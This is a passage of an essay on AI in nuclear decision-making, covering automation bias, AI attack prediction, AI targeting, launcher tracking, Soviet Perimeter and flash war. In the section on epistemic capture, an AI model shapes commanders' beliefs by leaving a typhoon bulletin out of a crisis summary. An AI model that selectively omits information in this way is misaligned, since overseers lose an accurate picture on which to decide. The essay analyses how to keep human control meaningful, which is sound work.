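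A careful person with the same screen and the same minute to decide might well have fired, so it is a little unfair to say that this crew simply trusted the machine too much. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for many years, put much of the blame on a culture that encouraged uncritical trust in the system. A nuclear warning crew would normally have more sensors to consult, and no warning crew can launch a missile on its own. But having a human in the loop, proper training and a strong wish not to kill allies did not stop the Patriot crew from firing.

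### The opposite mistake

A reviewer who rejected every alarm would catch every false one, so catching false alarms can't be the only measure of a reviewer. People sometimes reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had recognised a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data correctly showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them and had transmitted a military one. The crew may therefore have misread the system's data more than they distrusted it.

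The experimental evidence for aversion is weaker than the reported rates suggest. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44 percent of the cadets' trials and 45 percent of the public's, many times the rate of automation bias. But they count it whenever someone received correct advice and didn't change their answer. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so these figures would mean that people rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

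Unwarranted distrust of AI is still a risk in a crisis. If software correctly identifies a launch as a research rocket and the commander ignores it, the software has not helped. Telling crews to be more suspicious of AI would make them less likely to accept its errors but more likely to reject its correct answers.

### When the machine supplies the beliefs

A person with automation bias has a view of their own, or could form one, but gives it up. In September 2026, Shanahan warned in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the most advanced models also bring something "more insidious", which he called epistemic capture. His main message was that AI may do the most harm by changing the information around nuclear decisions, including by "shaping what commanders believe to be true". By epistemic capture, he seems to mean that the machine has supplied the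 beliefs behind a commander's judgment, so the commander has no separate view to give up.

In the invented crisis, submarines leave port ahead of a typhoon and the model warns of an attack. An officer with automation bias reads the typhoon bulletin but still accepts the warning. A captured officer never sees the bulletin, because the model left it out of the summary. He may reject the model's advice to put bombers on alert and feel independent, but he still believes the submarines had no innocent reason to leave, and his next decision will rest on that belief. Telling the first officer to trust his own judgment would help him, but the same advice could make the captured officer more confident in a false picture.

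A president's self-confidence doesn't help if he doesn't know that AI shaped his briefing. This is the best reply to a common argument against worrying about automation bias at the top. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders have too much confidence in themselves to defer to an AI on a nuclear launch, and adds that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time." That's probably right about a president who knows he is reading a machine's recommendation, but Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask.

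A forceful human adviser can also capture a president, but other advisers may correct that adviser. This is less likely if they all use the same model. Epistemic capture is a plausible risk, but experiments have not yet demonstrated it.

### Are people the safer part?

The usual evidence that people are safer than machines is the history of false alarms. Nobody launched in any of the five best-known cases, but five cases are too few to rule out a dangerously high failure rate. If each case is treated as an independent test of whether people will stop a false alarm, and people fail 45 percent of the time, five successes out of five would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). We also have no comparable record of what a modern AI system would have done with the same data.

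People also follow procedure, as the bomber crews did when they started their engines in June 1980, and they can panic. The most frightening case may be from October 1962, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By some accounts, its exhausted captain thought war had begun and wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close he came.

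Shanahan accepts that humans "are and will forever remain highly fallible", but argues that machines can't replicate their common sense, understanding of context and moral judgment. This seems a weak basis for a permanent rule, since machines may well catch up on some of these. A better argument for the human check is that people tend to make different mistakes from machines, so a reviewer can help without being more accurate than the machine. The reviewer in the earlier example misses a tenth of all false alarms, which would be a terrible rate for a warning system, but she still removes the other nine-tenths of the machine's false alarms as long as she judges each one independently.

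The same argument supports using machines to check people. A program on the Vincennes that prominently flagged the error in the report of a descending aircraft might have saved 290 lives. Because a mistaken launch is much worse than a delay, it would make sense to let either the person or the machine flag a possible error, and to require new evidence before the other can override it.

### What real control would require

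A reviewer needs enough time to do the check, and commanders can measure how long it takes in exercises. If comparing an alarm with the raw sensor data takes eight minutes and the reviewer has six, the reviewer can't finish the check, even if the rules require it. More staff can help with a stream of target nominations, but they help less with a single missile alarm, where the only real remedy is a policy that doesn't require such a quick answer.

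A reviewer needs a source of information that hasn't passed through the same model. For intelligence reports, that might be the original image or intercept, along with the reading of a colleague who didn't use AI. The design of the aircraft experiments suggests another safeguard: making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This takes time and people would find it annoying, but it creates a record of whether reviewers ever disagree with the machine.

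A written explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for these sources. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs make people verify the output themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Training should include many false alarms, which the Patriot crew's training did not emphasize. Instructors could plant errors in otherwise reliable software so that crews learn what its failures look like, and correct but surprising outputs so that they don't learn to reject everything. Reviewers also have to keep practising the task without AI. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites new research suggesting that relying on AI for a task can erode a person's ability to do it, and finds little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring the problem.

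The power to refuse is the hardest of these conditions to create. It means that an officer who overrides the machine in good faith keeps their career even if they were wrong, and the operation stops while someone resolves the disagreement. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders who wrote them are at fault. Current American policy leaves a gap here. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only analyses intelligence or recommends targets.

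The person doing the check must also be able to accept the risk of refusing to act. The officers preparing to intercept the Chinese ship could have waited a day, at the risk of losing track of it. A president with missile submarines safe at sea can doubt an alarm, even at the risk of losing the land-based missiles. A leader who fears losing the whole nuclear force in a first strike will find it much harder to refuse.

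## Predicting an enemy attack and striking first

Leaders who fear losing their whole nuclear force worry that an enemy can find the weapons and will decide to destroy them. Armed forces want AI to help them find an enemy's weapons and decide whether to strike. The software would look for signs that the enemy is about to launch and locate its missiles, so that commanders could destroy them on the ground. A false alarm about missiles in flight becomes clear within half an hour, because nothing lands, but there is no set time by which a false prediction of an attack would be disproved, and it can start a war with a country that wasn't going to attack.

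### From indicator to strike

Predicting an attack begins with indicators, events that should be more common before an attack than at other times, such as fuel lorries at a missile base or a burst of coded radio traffic. Innocent activity also produces them, and an enemy or a third party can fake many of them.

A program then combines the indicators into an estimate of how likely a launch is. Like a missile-warning classifier, it has no real attacks to learn from, so its designers must decide how much each indicator counts. Their choices amount to a theory of why the enemy would attack.

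Next, software searches satellite images for the launchers. *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart, 2018), a Reuters report, says that the agency that analyses American satellite imagery used AI to scan 12 million images in one year. At that volume, a classifier that wrongly saw a launcher in one image out of 10,000 would produce 1,200 false sightings. Finally, a planning tool matches weapons to targets and proposes a strike, based on guesses from the earlier steps that by then look like facts.

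The steps can also reinforce one another. When the estimate rises, analysts search harder for launchers, which produces more sightings, some of them false. If those sightings count as new indicators, the estimate rises again.

A government that strikes first may never find out whether the predicted attack was coming, but one that waits will. In early 2022, for example, the United States said publicly that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and the invasion proved it correct. Suppose software predicts 20 missile launches over several years, and the enemy intends only five of them. If the government waits each time, it will see five launches and learn that the software is right a quarter of the time, but if it strikes each time, it will see none and can claim to have prevented 20. Any retaliation will also look like proof that the enemy was hostile all along.

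Other evidence can still expose the mistake. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and could search the country, it established that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. A nuclear strike might destroy the sites that investigators would need to search.

### Project RYaN

In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to predict an enemy attack, mostly with people and paper. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers in May 1981 that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He announced a programme called RYaN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". KGB stations abroad received their first instructions that November, and a former officer said that their reports went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

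The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists the signs the officers had to look for. Some are obvious, such as missile submarines leaving port in a hurry. Others are less so, such as a large number of official cars parked at the White House, officials leaving receptions early and former presidents arriving in Washington. One entry covers units that stay in training areas "under the pretext to conduct exercises". An officer who followed it would treat a real exercise as a cover for war preparations.

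*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, reports that there were 292 indicators. If each had a 5 percent chance of appearing on an ordinary day, about 15 would appear every day even if no war was coming.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, described a cycle in which Moscow required officers to report alarming signs even if they doubted them, became alarmed by the reports, and then demanded more. Events unrelated to the list could also seem to confirm the theory. When President Reagan announced plans for a missile shield in 1983, KGB leaders thought it "jibed beautifully with the RYAN concept", according to a former officer's account from the Nuclear Museum.

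The KGB's computer model, which was separate from the list, compared Soviet and American strength rather than looking for war preparations. PFIAB, a board that advises the American president on intelligence, described it in 1990. KGB analysts compared strength because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model used 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. It fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against that. The analysts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40, and by 1984 the model put it at 45.

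A stagnant Soviet economy could therefore bring the predicted danger closer even if nothing changed in Washington. One source, whose name is still secret, claimed that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of falling below 40. PFIAB found no evidence that the model was connected to military plans and couldn't tell how much it influenced the Politburo.

It is also unclear how frightened Soviet leaders were. In 1997 Fischer concluded that the war scare was genuine. In his later commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, he says he was among those mesmerized by the stark KGB cables and calls for a more balanced view. He quotes Andropov telling the East German security minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war." The last KGB chairman dismissed RYaN as "window dressing" that mostly produced reports that nobody planned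 to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

The evidence that RYaN nearly caused a war is therefore weak. The evidence that it encouraged false reports is stronger, though much of it depends on Gordievsky. The East German files give his account some support. In August 1984 a senior KGB officer told his East German counterpart that the indicators needed revision and worried about "the problem of not getting deceived".

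An AI system would have no career to protect, so it wouldn't share an intelligence officer's motive for reporting things he doubted. But people would still choose its indicators, and if it were trained on reports like RYaN's, it would learn to produce the kind of reports headquarters had wanted.

Detecting more isn't always safer, either. In November 1983 Soviet air forces went on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that practised the release of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness. PFIAB calls this a fortunate decision, made "in ignorance" of how worried the Soviets were. Software that correctly flagged the Soviet alert as a sign of war might have led him to advise raising it.

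PFIAB thought American analysts had been too quick to settle on a reassuring explanation. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, with its rough odds and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. This would be a good rule for prediction software too, because exactly the same indicators can fit an enemy that is preparing to attack and one that thinks it is about to be attacked, and the two call for very different responses.

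### Left of launch

Officers use "left of launch" for operations that stop a missile before it is fired, because events before the launch appear to its left on a timeline. These operations include cyberattacks and electronic jamming, and some writers also include bombing.

Stewart gives the clearest public evidence that AI is part of this work. US officials told him in 2018 that several classified programmes were exploring how AI could anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and track mobile launchers. The administration wanted $83 million for one of them, more than three times the programme's previous budget. One official said an early prototype for tracking launchers was already being tested. Some officials expected parts of the work to be usable in the early 2020s, but the report can't show whether that happened.

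Officials argued that earlier warning from these programmes would leave time for diplomacy as well as for a strike. General John Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, worried about the pace. He said AI "could force you onto that ladder if you don't put the safeguards in", referring to the ladder of escalation.

American policy has since become more explicit. An executive order of January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), requires plans for a national missile defence that can defeat missile attacks "prior to launch and in the boost phase". The order also says the United States will guarantee its own second-strike capability, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump issues executive order for 'Iron Dome for America'* reports. A rival could easily conclude that the United States wants to remove other countries' ability to retaliate while keeping its own.

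The project is now called Golden Dome. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, has named left-of-launch systems among its greatest potential benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). He also said he would rely on AI to process enormous amounts of data, but he did not say that AI would choose targets before launch. The Aerospace Corporation (2025) counts $9.2 billion for space-based tracking of threats before and after launch, and Aerospace America reports a $1.1 billion request for space-based sensors that detect moving targets. Such sensors could supply data to an AI tracker, but the budgets don't prove that anyone has built a tracker that works.

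The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further and argues that the AI behind recent strikes on Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. This is an inference from contracts and officers' statements. Its most concrete figures come from Rhombus, a company whose software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate. That rate means little unless we know what the software was predicting. A program that predicted every day that there would be no nuclear war would have been right every time so far, but it could never warn of an attack.

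### Targets in Gaza and Iran

The most detailed accounts of AI proposing targets in large numbers come from Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army had approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of its results and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army didn't strike everyone on the list.

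The Israeli army rejects much of this account. It says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers are anonymous and no outsider has audited the program, so the review time and the error rate remain allegations. The army has been more open about the number of targets it produces. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021.

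American forces worked on a similar scale in Iran, where Central Command said it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. The Washington Post reported that the Maven targeting system, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that AI was helping sift data but said that humans decided what to shoot. These accounts don't establish how long anyone spent checking a target or how often the software was wrong.

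The worst known mistake of the war was a strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people by Iranian counts. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to old target data, which still showed the school as part of a neighbouring naval base. No public proof shows that AI selected the building, and planners could have made the same mistake without AI. But staff who must approve hundreds of targets a day have less time to notice that the data is out of date.

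Little of this applies directly to a planned nuclear strike. Planners study nuclear targets for years, these targets are far fewer than the suspected militants in Gaza, and only the president can order an American nuclear strike. It is unlikely that anyone would approve a nuclear target in 20 seconds.

It applies much better to a conventional war in which some of the targets have a nuclear role. A hurried reviewer could correctly confirm that a bunker is a military command post without learning that it also controls nuclear missiles. If the bunker were then attacked, its owner would have to decide whether a nuclear first strike had begun.

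The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came close to this. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear infrastructure, and says, without giving evidence, that India launched such an attack in 2025. India did strike the Nur Khan air base, which is near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and an air base at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where many analysts suspect that Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. An Indian air marshal denied hitting the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. None of this shows that AI chose the targets or that India meant to threaten the arsenal, but Pakistani commanders had to guess at India's intentions while the strikes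 were under way.

In a more hopeful example from the same two countries, Rhombus officials say their software helped calm a flare-up by identifying activity at Pakistani bases "that could have been mistaken for nuclear arms escalation", according to The New Republic. This is a company's claim about its own product. If it's true, this is probably the best use of such software, because wrongly predicting an attack is far more dangerous when someone is ready to strike first.

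### Finding every launcher

A state keeps its second-strike capability by putting some of its nuclear weapons on vehicles that are hard to find, usually lorries or submarines. Shanahan argues that AI able to locate these weapons reliably could destroy a state's confidence that it can retaliate, and so increase the incentive to strike first.

Sceptics reply that finding most of an enemy's weapons wouldn't persuade a sane leader to start a nuclear war. Suppose the enemy has 40 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 40 is only about 1.5 percent (0.9⁴⁰), and on average four survive.

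Even 90 percent would be remarkable, because launchers move. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that intelligence on a launcher in a forest may be slightly out of date, so the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to destroy it. After 30 minutes at 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If each warhead destroyed launchers within three kilometres, covering the circle would take at least 44, though roads and terrain would narrow the search.

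Past wars mostly support the sceptics. In 1991 coalition aircraft carried out more than a thousand strikes while hunting Iraq's Scud missiles, but the US Air Force's own survey couldn't confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Israel did much better in June 2025, when it claimed to have disabled about half of Iran's launchers, but Iran kept firing until the ceasefire. Submarines are harder still to find, because seawater blocks most light and radio waves, and AI can't recover a signal that no sensor has picked up. States may also hide their launchers from AI, as some experts at RAND's 2017 workshops expected.

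In their calculations, the sceptics treat each launcher as a separate problem. If software detected a pattern in how the crews choose their hiding places, it might find nearly all the launchers at once, but a single good camouflage trick might also hide them all.

The larger problem is that the owner of the launchers doesn't know how well the tracker works. Suppose the tracker finds only 20 percent of the 40 launchers, so 32 would survive a strike. The owner thinks this is the most likely case, but sees a one-in-five chance that the tracker finds 95 percent. Only two launchers would then survive, and missile defences might shoot down their missiles. The owner therefore has to plan for a one-in-five chance of having no deterrent, even though the tracker actually misses most of the launchers.

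The state that built the tracker can't easily reassure its rival. If the system works, revealing how well would help the rival hide. If it doesn't, the state may prefer to let its rival worry, and the rival would have little reason to believe an admission of failure. Shanahan similarly thinks the mere perception that a state is using AI in nuclear command could be destabilising.

Conventional weapons could add to the fear. Vaddi suggests that drones already circling nearby could destroy a mobile launcher faster than a nuclear missile could, and that the United States might then need fewer nuclear weapons. That would be a benefit, but a president might be more willing to order such an attack because it wouldn't be nuclear. He also imagines a president approving a whole attack option once, after which autonomous weapons hit the individual targets without further approval.

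A state that fears a first strike can build more launchers and decoys, which is expensive but fairly safe. It can also prepare to launch on warning or, more drastically, arrange for automatic retaliation. In a crisis, its quickest option is to send submarines to sea and move launchers out of their bases. The KGB's catalogue listed both moves as signs of an imminent attack, and a modern prediction program would probably count them too.

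## Automatic retaliation and clashes between automated forces

In the last decade of the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system for nearly automatic retaliation. Russians call it Perimeter, and Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand because it is meant to strike back after the country's leaders are dead.

### The Dead Hand

The most detailed account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped develop Perimeter and later described it to *Wired* magazine. He dated its start to 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, give much the same sequence:

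1. A senior official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it is dormant.
2. Ground sensors measure shaking, radiation and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors register one, the system tests its lines to the General Staff, the top military command. If the lines work and no more signs of attack appear for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because someone is still alive to give orders.
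4. If the lines are dead, the authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.

On this account, the software moves the power to order a strike from the General Staff to a few junior people underground, but doesn't order the strike itself.

If those officers go ahead, they launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Blair writes that the rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting orders that fire the missiles without any help from local crews. Soviet forces rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, the station's signal launched a command rocket, and the rocket's signal fired a missile from Kazakhstan towards Kamchatka. American intelligence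 tracked both launches, which looked like an ordinary test.

The biggest uncertainty is how much the people in the bunker decide. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", which sounds more like turning keys than exercising judgment, though he later called the system semi-automatic. In an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, went further and said there was "no need for anyone to push a button." But another general interviewed for the same project said the Soviets had rejected an automatic trigger as too dangerous, and a missile engineer said they had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. The Soviets most likely designed a fully automatic version, decided against it and built the one with officers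 in it, which fits most of the testimony but not Korobushin's.

Perimeter's present state is even less clear. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 2018 that Russia had modernised the system, according to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* No public evidence shows that the upgrade included a trained AI model.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely. Korobushin said that Soviet satellites could spot an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the military didn't treat it as confirmed until radars detected it about 14 minutes before. A leader who feared dying in those 14 minutes had a strong reason to launch on a warning that might be false. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he was killed. This is a good argument, but it depends on the system acting only after a nuclear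 explosion.

Even so, an explosion could cause a false indication of attack. When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin replied only that the system was not switched on, and that the military would activate it in a crisis. An earthquake produces no radiation, so the other sensors should rule it out. A single nuclear weapon that went off in Moscow by accident, or that a third party had planted, would be much harder to rule out. It could satisfy every sensor and cut the lines to the General Staff, and none of the sensors can identify whose bomb it was. RAND treats a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three main pathways to an inadvertent nuclear conflict.

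The United States dealt with the same fear in a cruder way. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### A proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that presidents have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but submarine-launched missiles take about 15 minutes. They quote an engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with hardly any warning and destroy the command network first.

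They consider three conventional options. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on lorries and trains. It could strike first on intelligence of a coming attack, despite the dangers of relying on prediction. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its rivals, hoping that shared fear would lead to an arms control agreement. Their fourth option is AI software that would detect an attack, pick the matching response from those the president had chosen in advance, and direct it.

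Lowther and McGiffin are more tentative than their title. They write that the United States "may need" such a system, that the failures of AI are numerous, and that they mainly want people to face the problem of time. They also say their system would differ significantly from Perimeter. The difference makes it far more dangerous, because Perimeter waits for a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leaders, while their system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, the kind of judgment that went wrong in 1960 and 1983.

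A false positive in automatic retaliation would be fatal because nobody can recall the missiles. In the illustrative figures for missile warning, a leader who wrongly retaliated to 1 percent of serious false alarms would cause an accidental war about once in 1,000 years. A machine that launched on every serious alarm would cause one about every ten years. To match the leader, the machine would need a hundred times fewer false alarms. Designers could add more checks, but these would use up some of the time the proposal is meant to save.

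In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) argues that warning time has not shrunk much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile over long distances, so it gives a president more warning, even if its target is harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast are a danger to Washington, but they have been for decades. Both points are persuasive, though the second still leaves Washington at risk.

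O'Brien's other objection is that the system's data may be unreliable. An adversary has every reason to flood American sensors with misleading information before a crisis, and the satellites and networks that supply the data become targets once fighting starts. Lowther and McGiffin mention the program that mastered the board game Go, but O'Brien replies that a Go player can always see where the stones are. He also asks how a system tolerant enough to ignore lost or strange data would respond to a surprise attack any better than people.

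An enemy who wanted to escape retaliation by a system like Perimeter could fake the signal that the leaders are alive, so that authority to launch never passed to the bunker. A third party who wanted a war could try to trigger the system by faking the explosions and cutting the communication lines. Attackers seem willing to exploit such weaknesses. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a weakness in a rival's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

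The best argument for a dead hand is that it makes retaliation certain. According to the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, the political scientist Nathan Orlando grants in an article in the journal *Survival* that deterrence is stronger when strikes will go ahead whatever happens to the command network. But he opposes letting AI decide on a launch, because it also raises the risk of irreversible escalation. He adds that an attacker who merely suspects that retaliation is automatic may hold back. If so, a country can get some of the deterrent benefit without building an automatic system.

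Automatic launch also wouldn't stop any incoming warheads. It would save American lives only by deterring an attack, as a survivable force would. Lowther and McGiffin's objection that a survivable force means accepting many American deaths in a first strike therefore applies to their own system too. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, or sealed orders in submarines, which seem much better ways to achieve the same deterrence.

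### Automation as a threat

Retaliation is the defensive use. A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten others into giving way.

A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the state that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, since only the other driver can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer would make the threat believable in the same way, because the risk of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching unless someone programmed it to take that risk into account.

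The target's choice comes down to a small sum. It should back down if

(p − q) × C > B

where p is the chance of a nuclear strike if it defies the threat, q is the chance of one if it obeys, C is the cost of a strike and B is the value of defying. Suppose B is 1 and C is 20. The target should then back down only if defiance raises the chance of a strike by more than 5 percentage points. If a human leader would carry out the threat 3 percent of the time and never strikes otherwise, the target should defy him. If a machine would carry it out 80 percent of the time, the target should give in, provided the machine doesn't also fire at people who obey.

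Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Participants then read a version in which he explicitly promises to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. In one form of this threat, people decide whether to launch, and in the other, AI launches automatically when Russia's warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. Each member of the public saw one form, while the MPs saw both in random order.

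Making the threat explicit had a clear effect. In the first public sample, the share who thought a Russian nuclear strike likely if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent. Automating the threat had a less consistent effect.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
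| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

*Each row compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that people control.*

Participants in the first sample read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the other two samples to make the test harder.

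In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August 2026 summary of the work for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down." Only the first sample showed both effects. The second sample found the threat more credible but was not significantly more willing to back down, while the MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat significantly more credible.

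The results also fit the steering-wheel theory less well than they seem to. Among the first sample, automation raised the perceived chance of a strike by about 12 points if NATO defied Putin, and the perceived chance of a mistaken strike by about 13 points if NATO obeyed. The gap between these two chances, which is what should matter, didn't grow. For the MPs it was 12.2 points with people in control and 10.9 with the computer. Yet both the first sample and the MPs became less willing to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with a computer, or found it easier to justify retreating from one. Simple dread would also explain the reluctance.

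The survey removed doubt about whether the system was on by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. In practice, Putin could announce a machine and keep a secret off switch, and his enemies would suspect as much. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubt could weaken the threat. The experiment also gave NATO no chance to jam the sensors, make a counter-threat or automate its own weapons, in which case neither side would win.

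It also did not test whether any leader would want such a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz think most would not. The most likely exceptions are states that fear losing their ability to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues add regimes that fear their own officers, since automation could keep control with a few trusted people. A loose form of the threat is already in use. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

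### Flash war

According to the 2026 article, states may also automate because AI could speed up conventional war so much that they fear defeat before their leaders can react. If two states hand their conventional and cyber defences to fast software, the programs could fight each other before anyone has decided to, which writers call a flash war.

In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warns that one country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. The following invented case begins with states A and B already in a naval stand-off.

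| Time | What happens | What the other state sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A faulty update garbles traffic at A's satellite ground station. A's software classifies this as an intrusion and disables a server in B that the traffic passed through. | B loses a server that also carries early-warning data. |
| 10 seconds | B's software treats the loss as an attack and jams one of A's satellite links. | A loses a link that carries both ordinary messages and nuclear orders. |
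| 40 seconds | A's software turns patrolling drones towards the jammer. | B's radars show aircraft approaching while its warning network is damaged. |
| 2 minutes | B's air defences, set to automatic, shoot down the drones. | A has lost aircraft. |
| 6 minutes | Officials in both capitals join their first conference calls. | Each side has genuine records of an attack by the other. |

Nobody ordered any of this, and after the first misreading every program worked as designed. People still control the nuclear weapons on both sides, but they become involved only at minute six, when each side believes the other has tried to blind it.

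Whether such an exchange grows or fades depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is 1.5 times as strong as the last, the tenth is about 58 times as strong as the original provocation. If every response is 0.8 times as strong as the last, the tenth is about 11% as strong as the original. A cautious program on one side may not be enough to prevent escalation. If side A responds at 0.9 times the strength of the last attack and side B at 1.5 times, each full round still makes the attacks 1.35 times as strong. Side A can test its own software without finding this out, because side B's settings are secret.

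The usual comparison for a clash between automated forces is the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of value in minutes. It is a good comparison for how such a clash starts, because trading programs that each followed sensible rules sold to one another, and the falling prices triggered more selling.

The flash crash of May 2010 is a poor comparison for how a clash between automated forces would end. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Regulators had access to everyone's records and still took months to work out what had happened. Military adversaries have no shared authority that can stop both sides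 at once. They can't cancel a shot, and they keep their records secret. Each side could build a pause into its own software, but it would risk the other side continuing.

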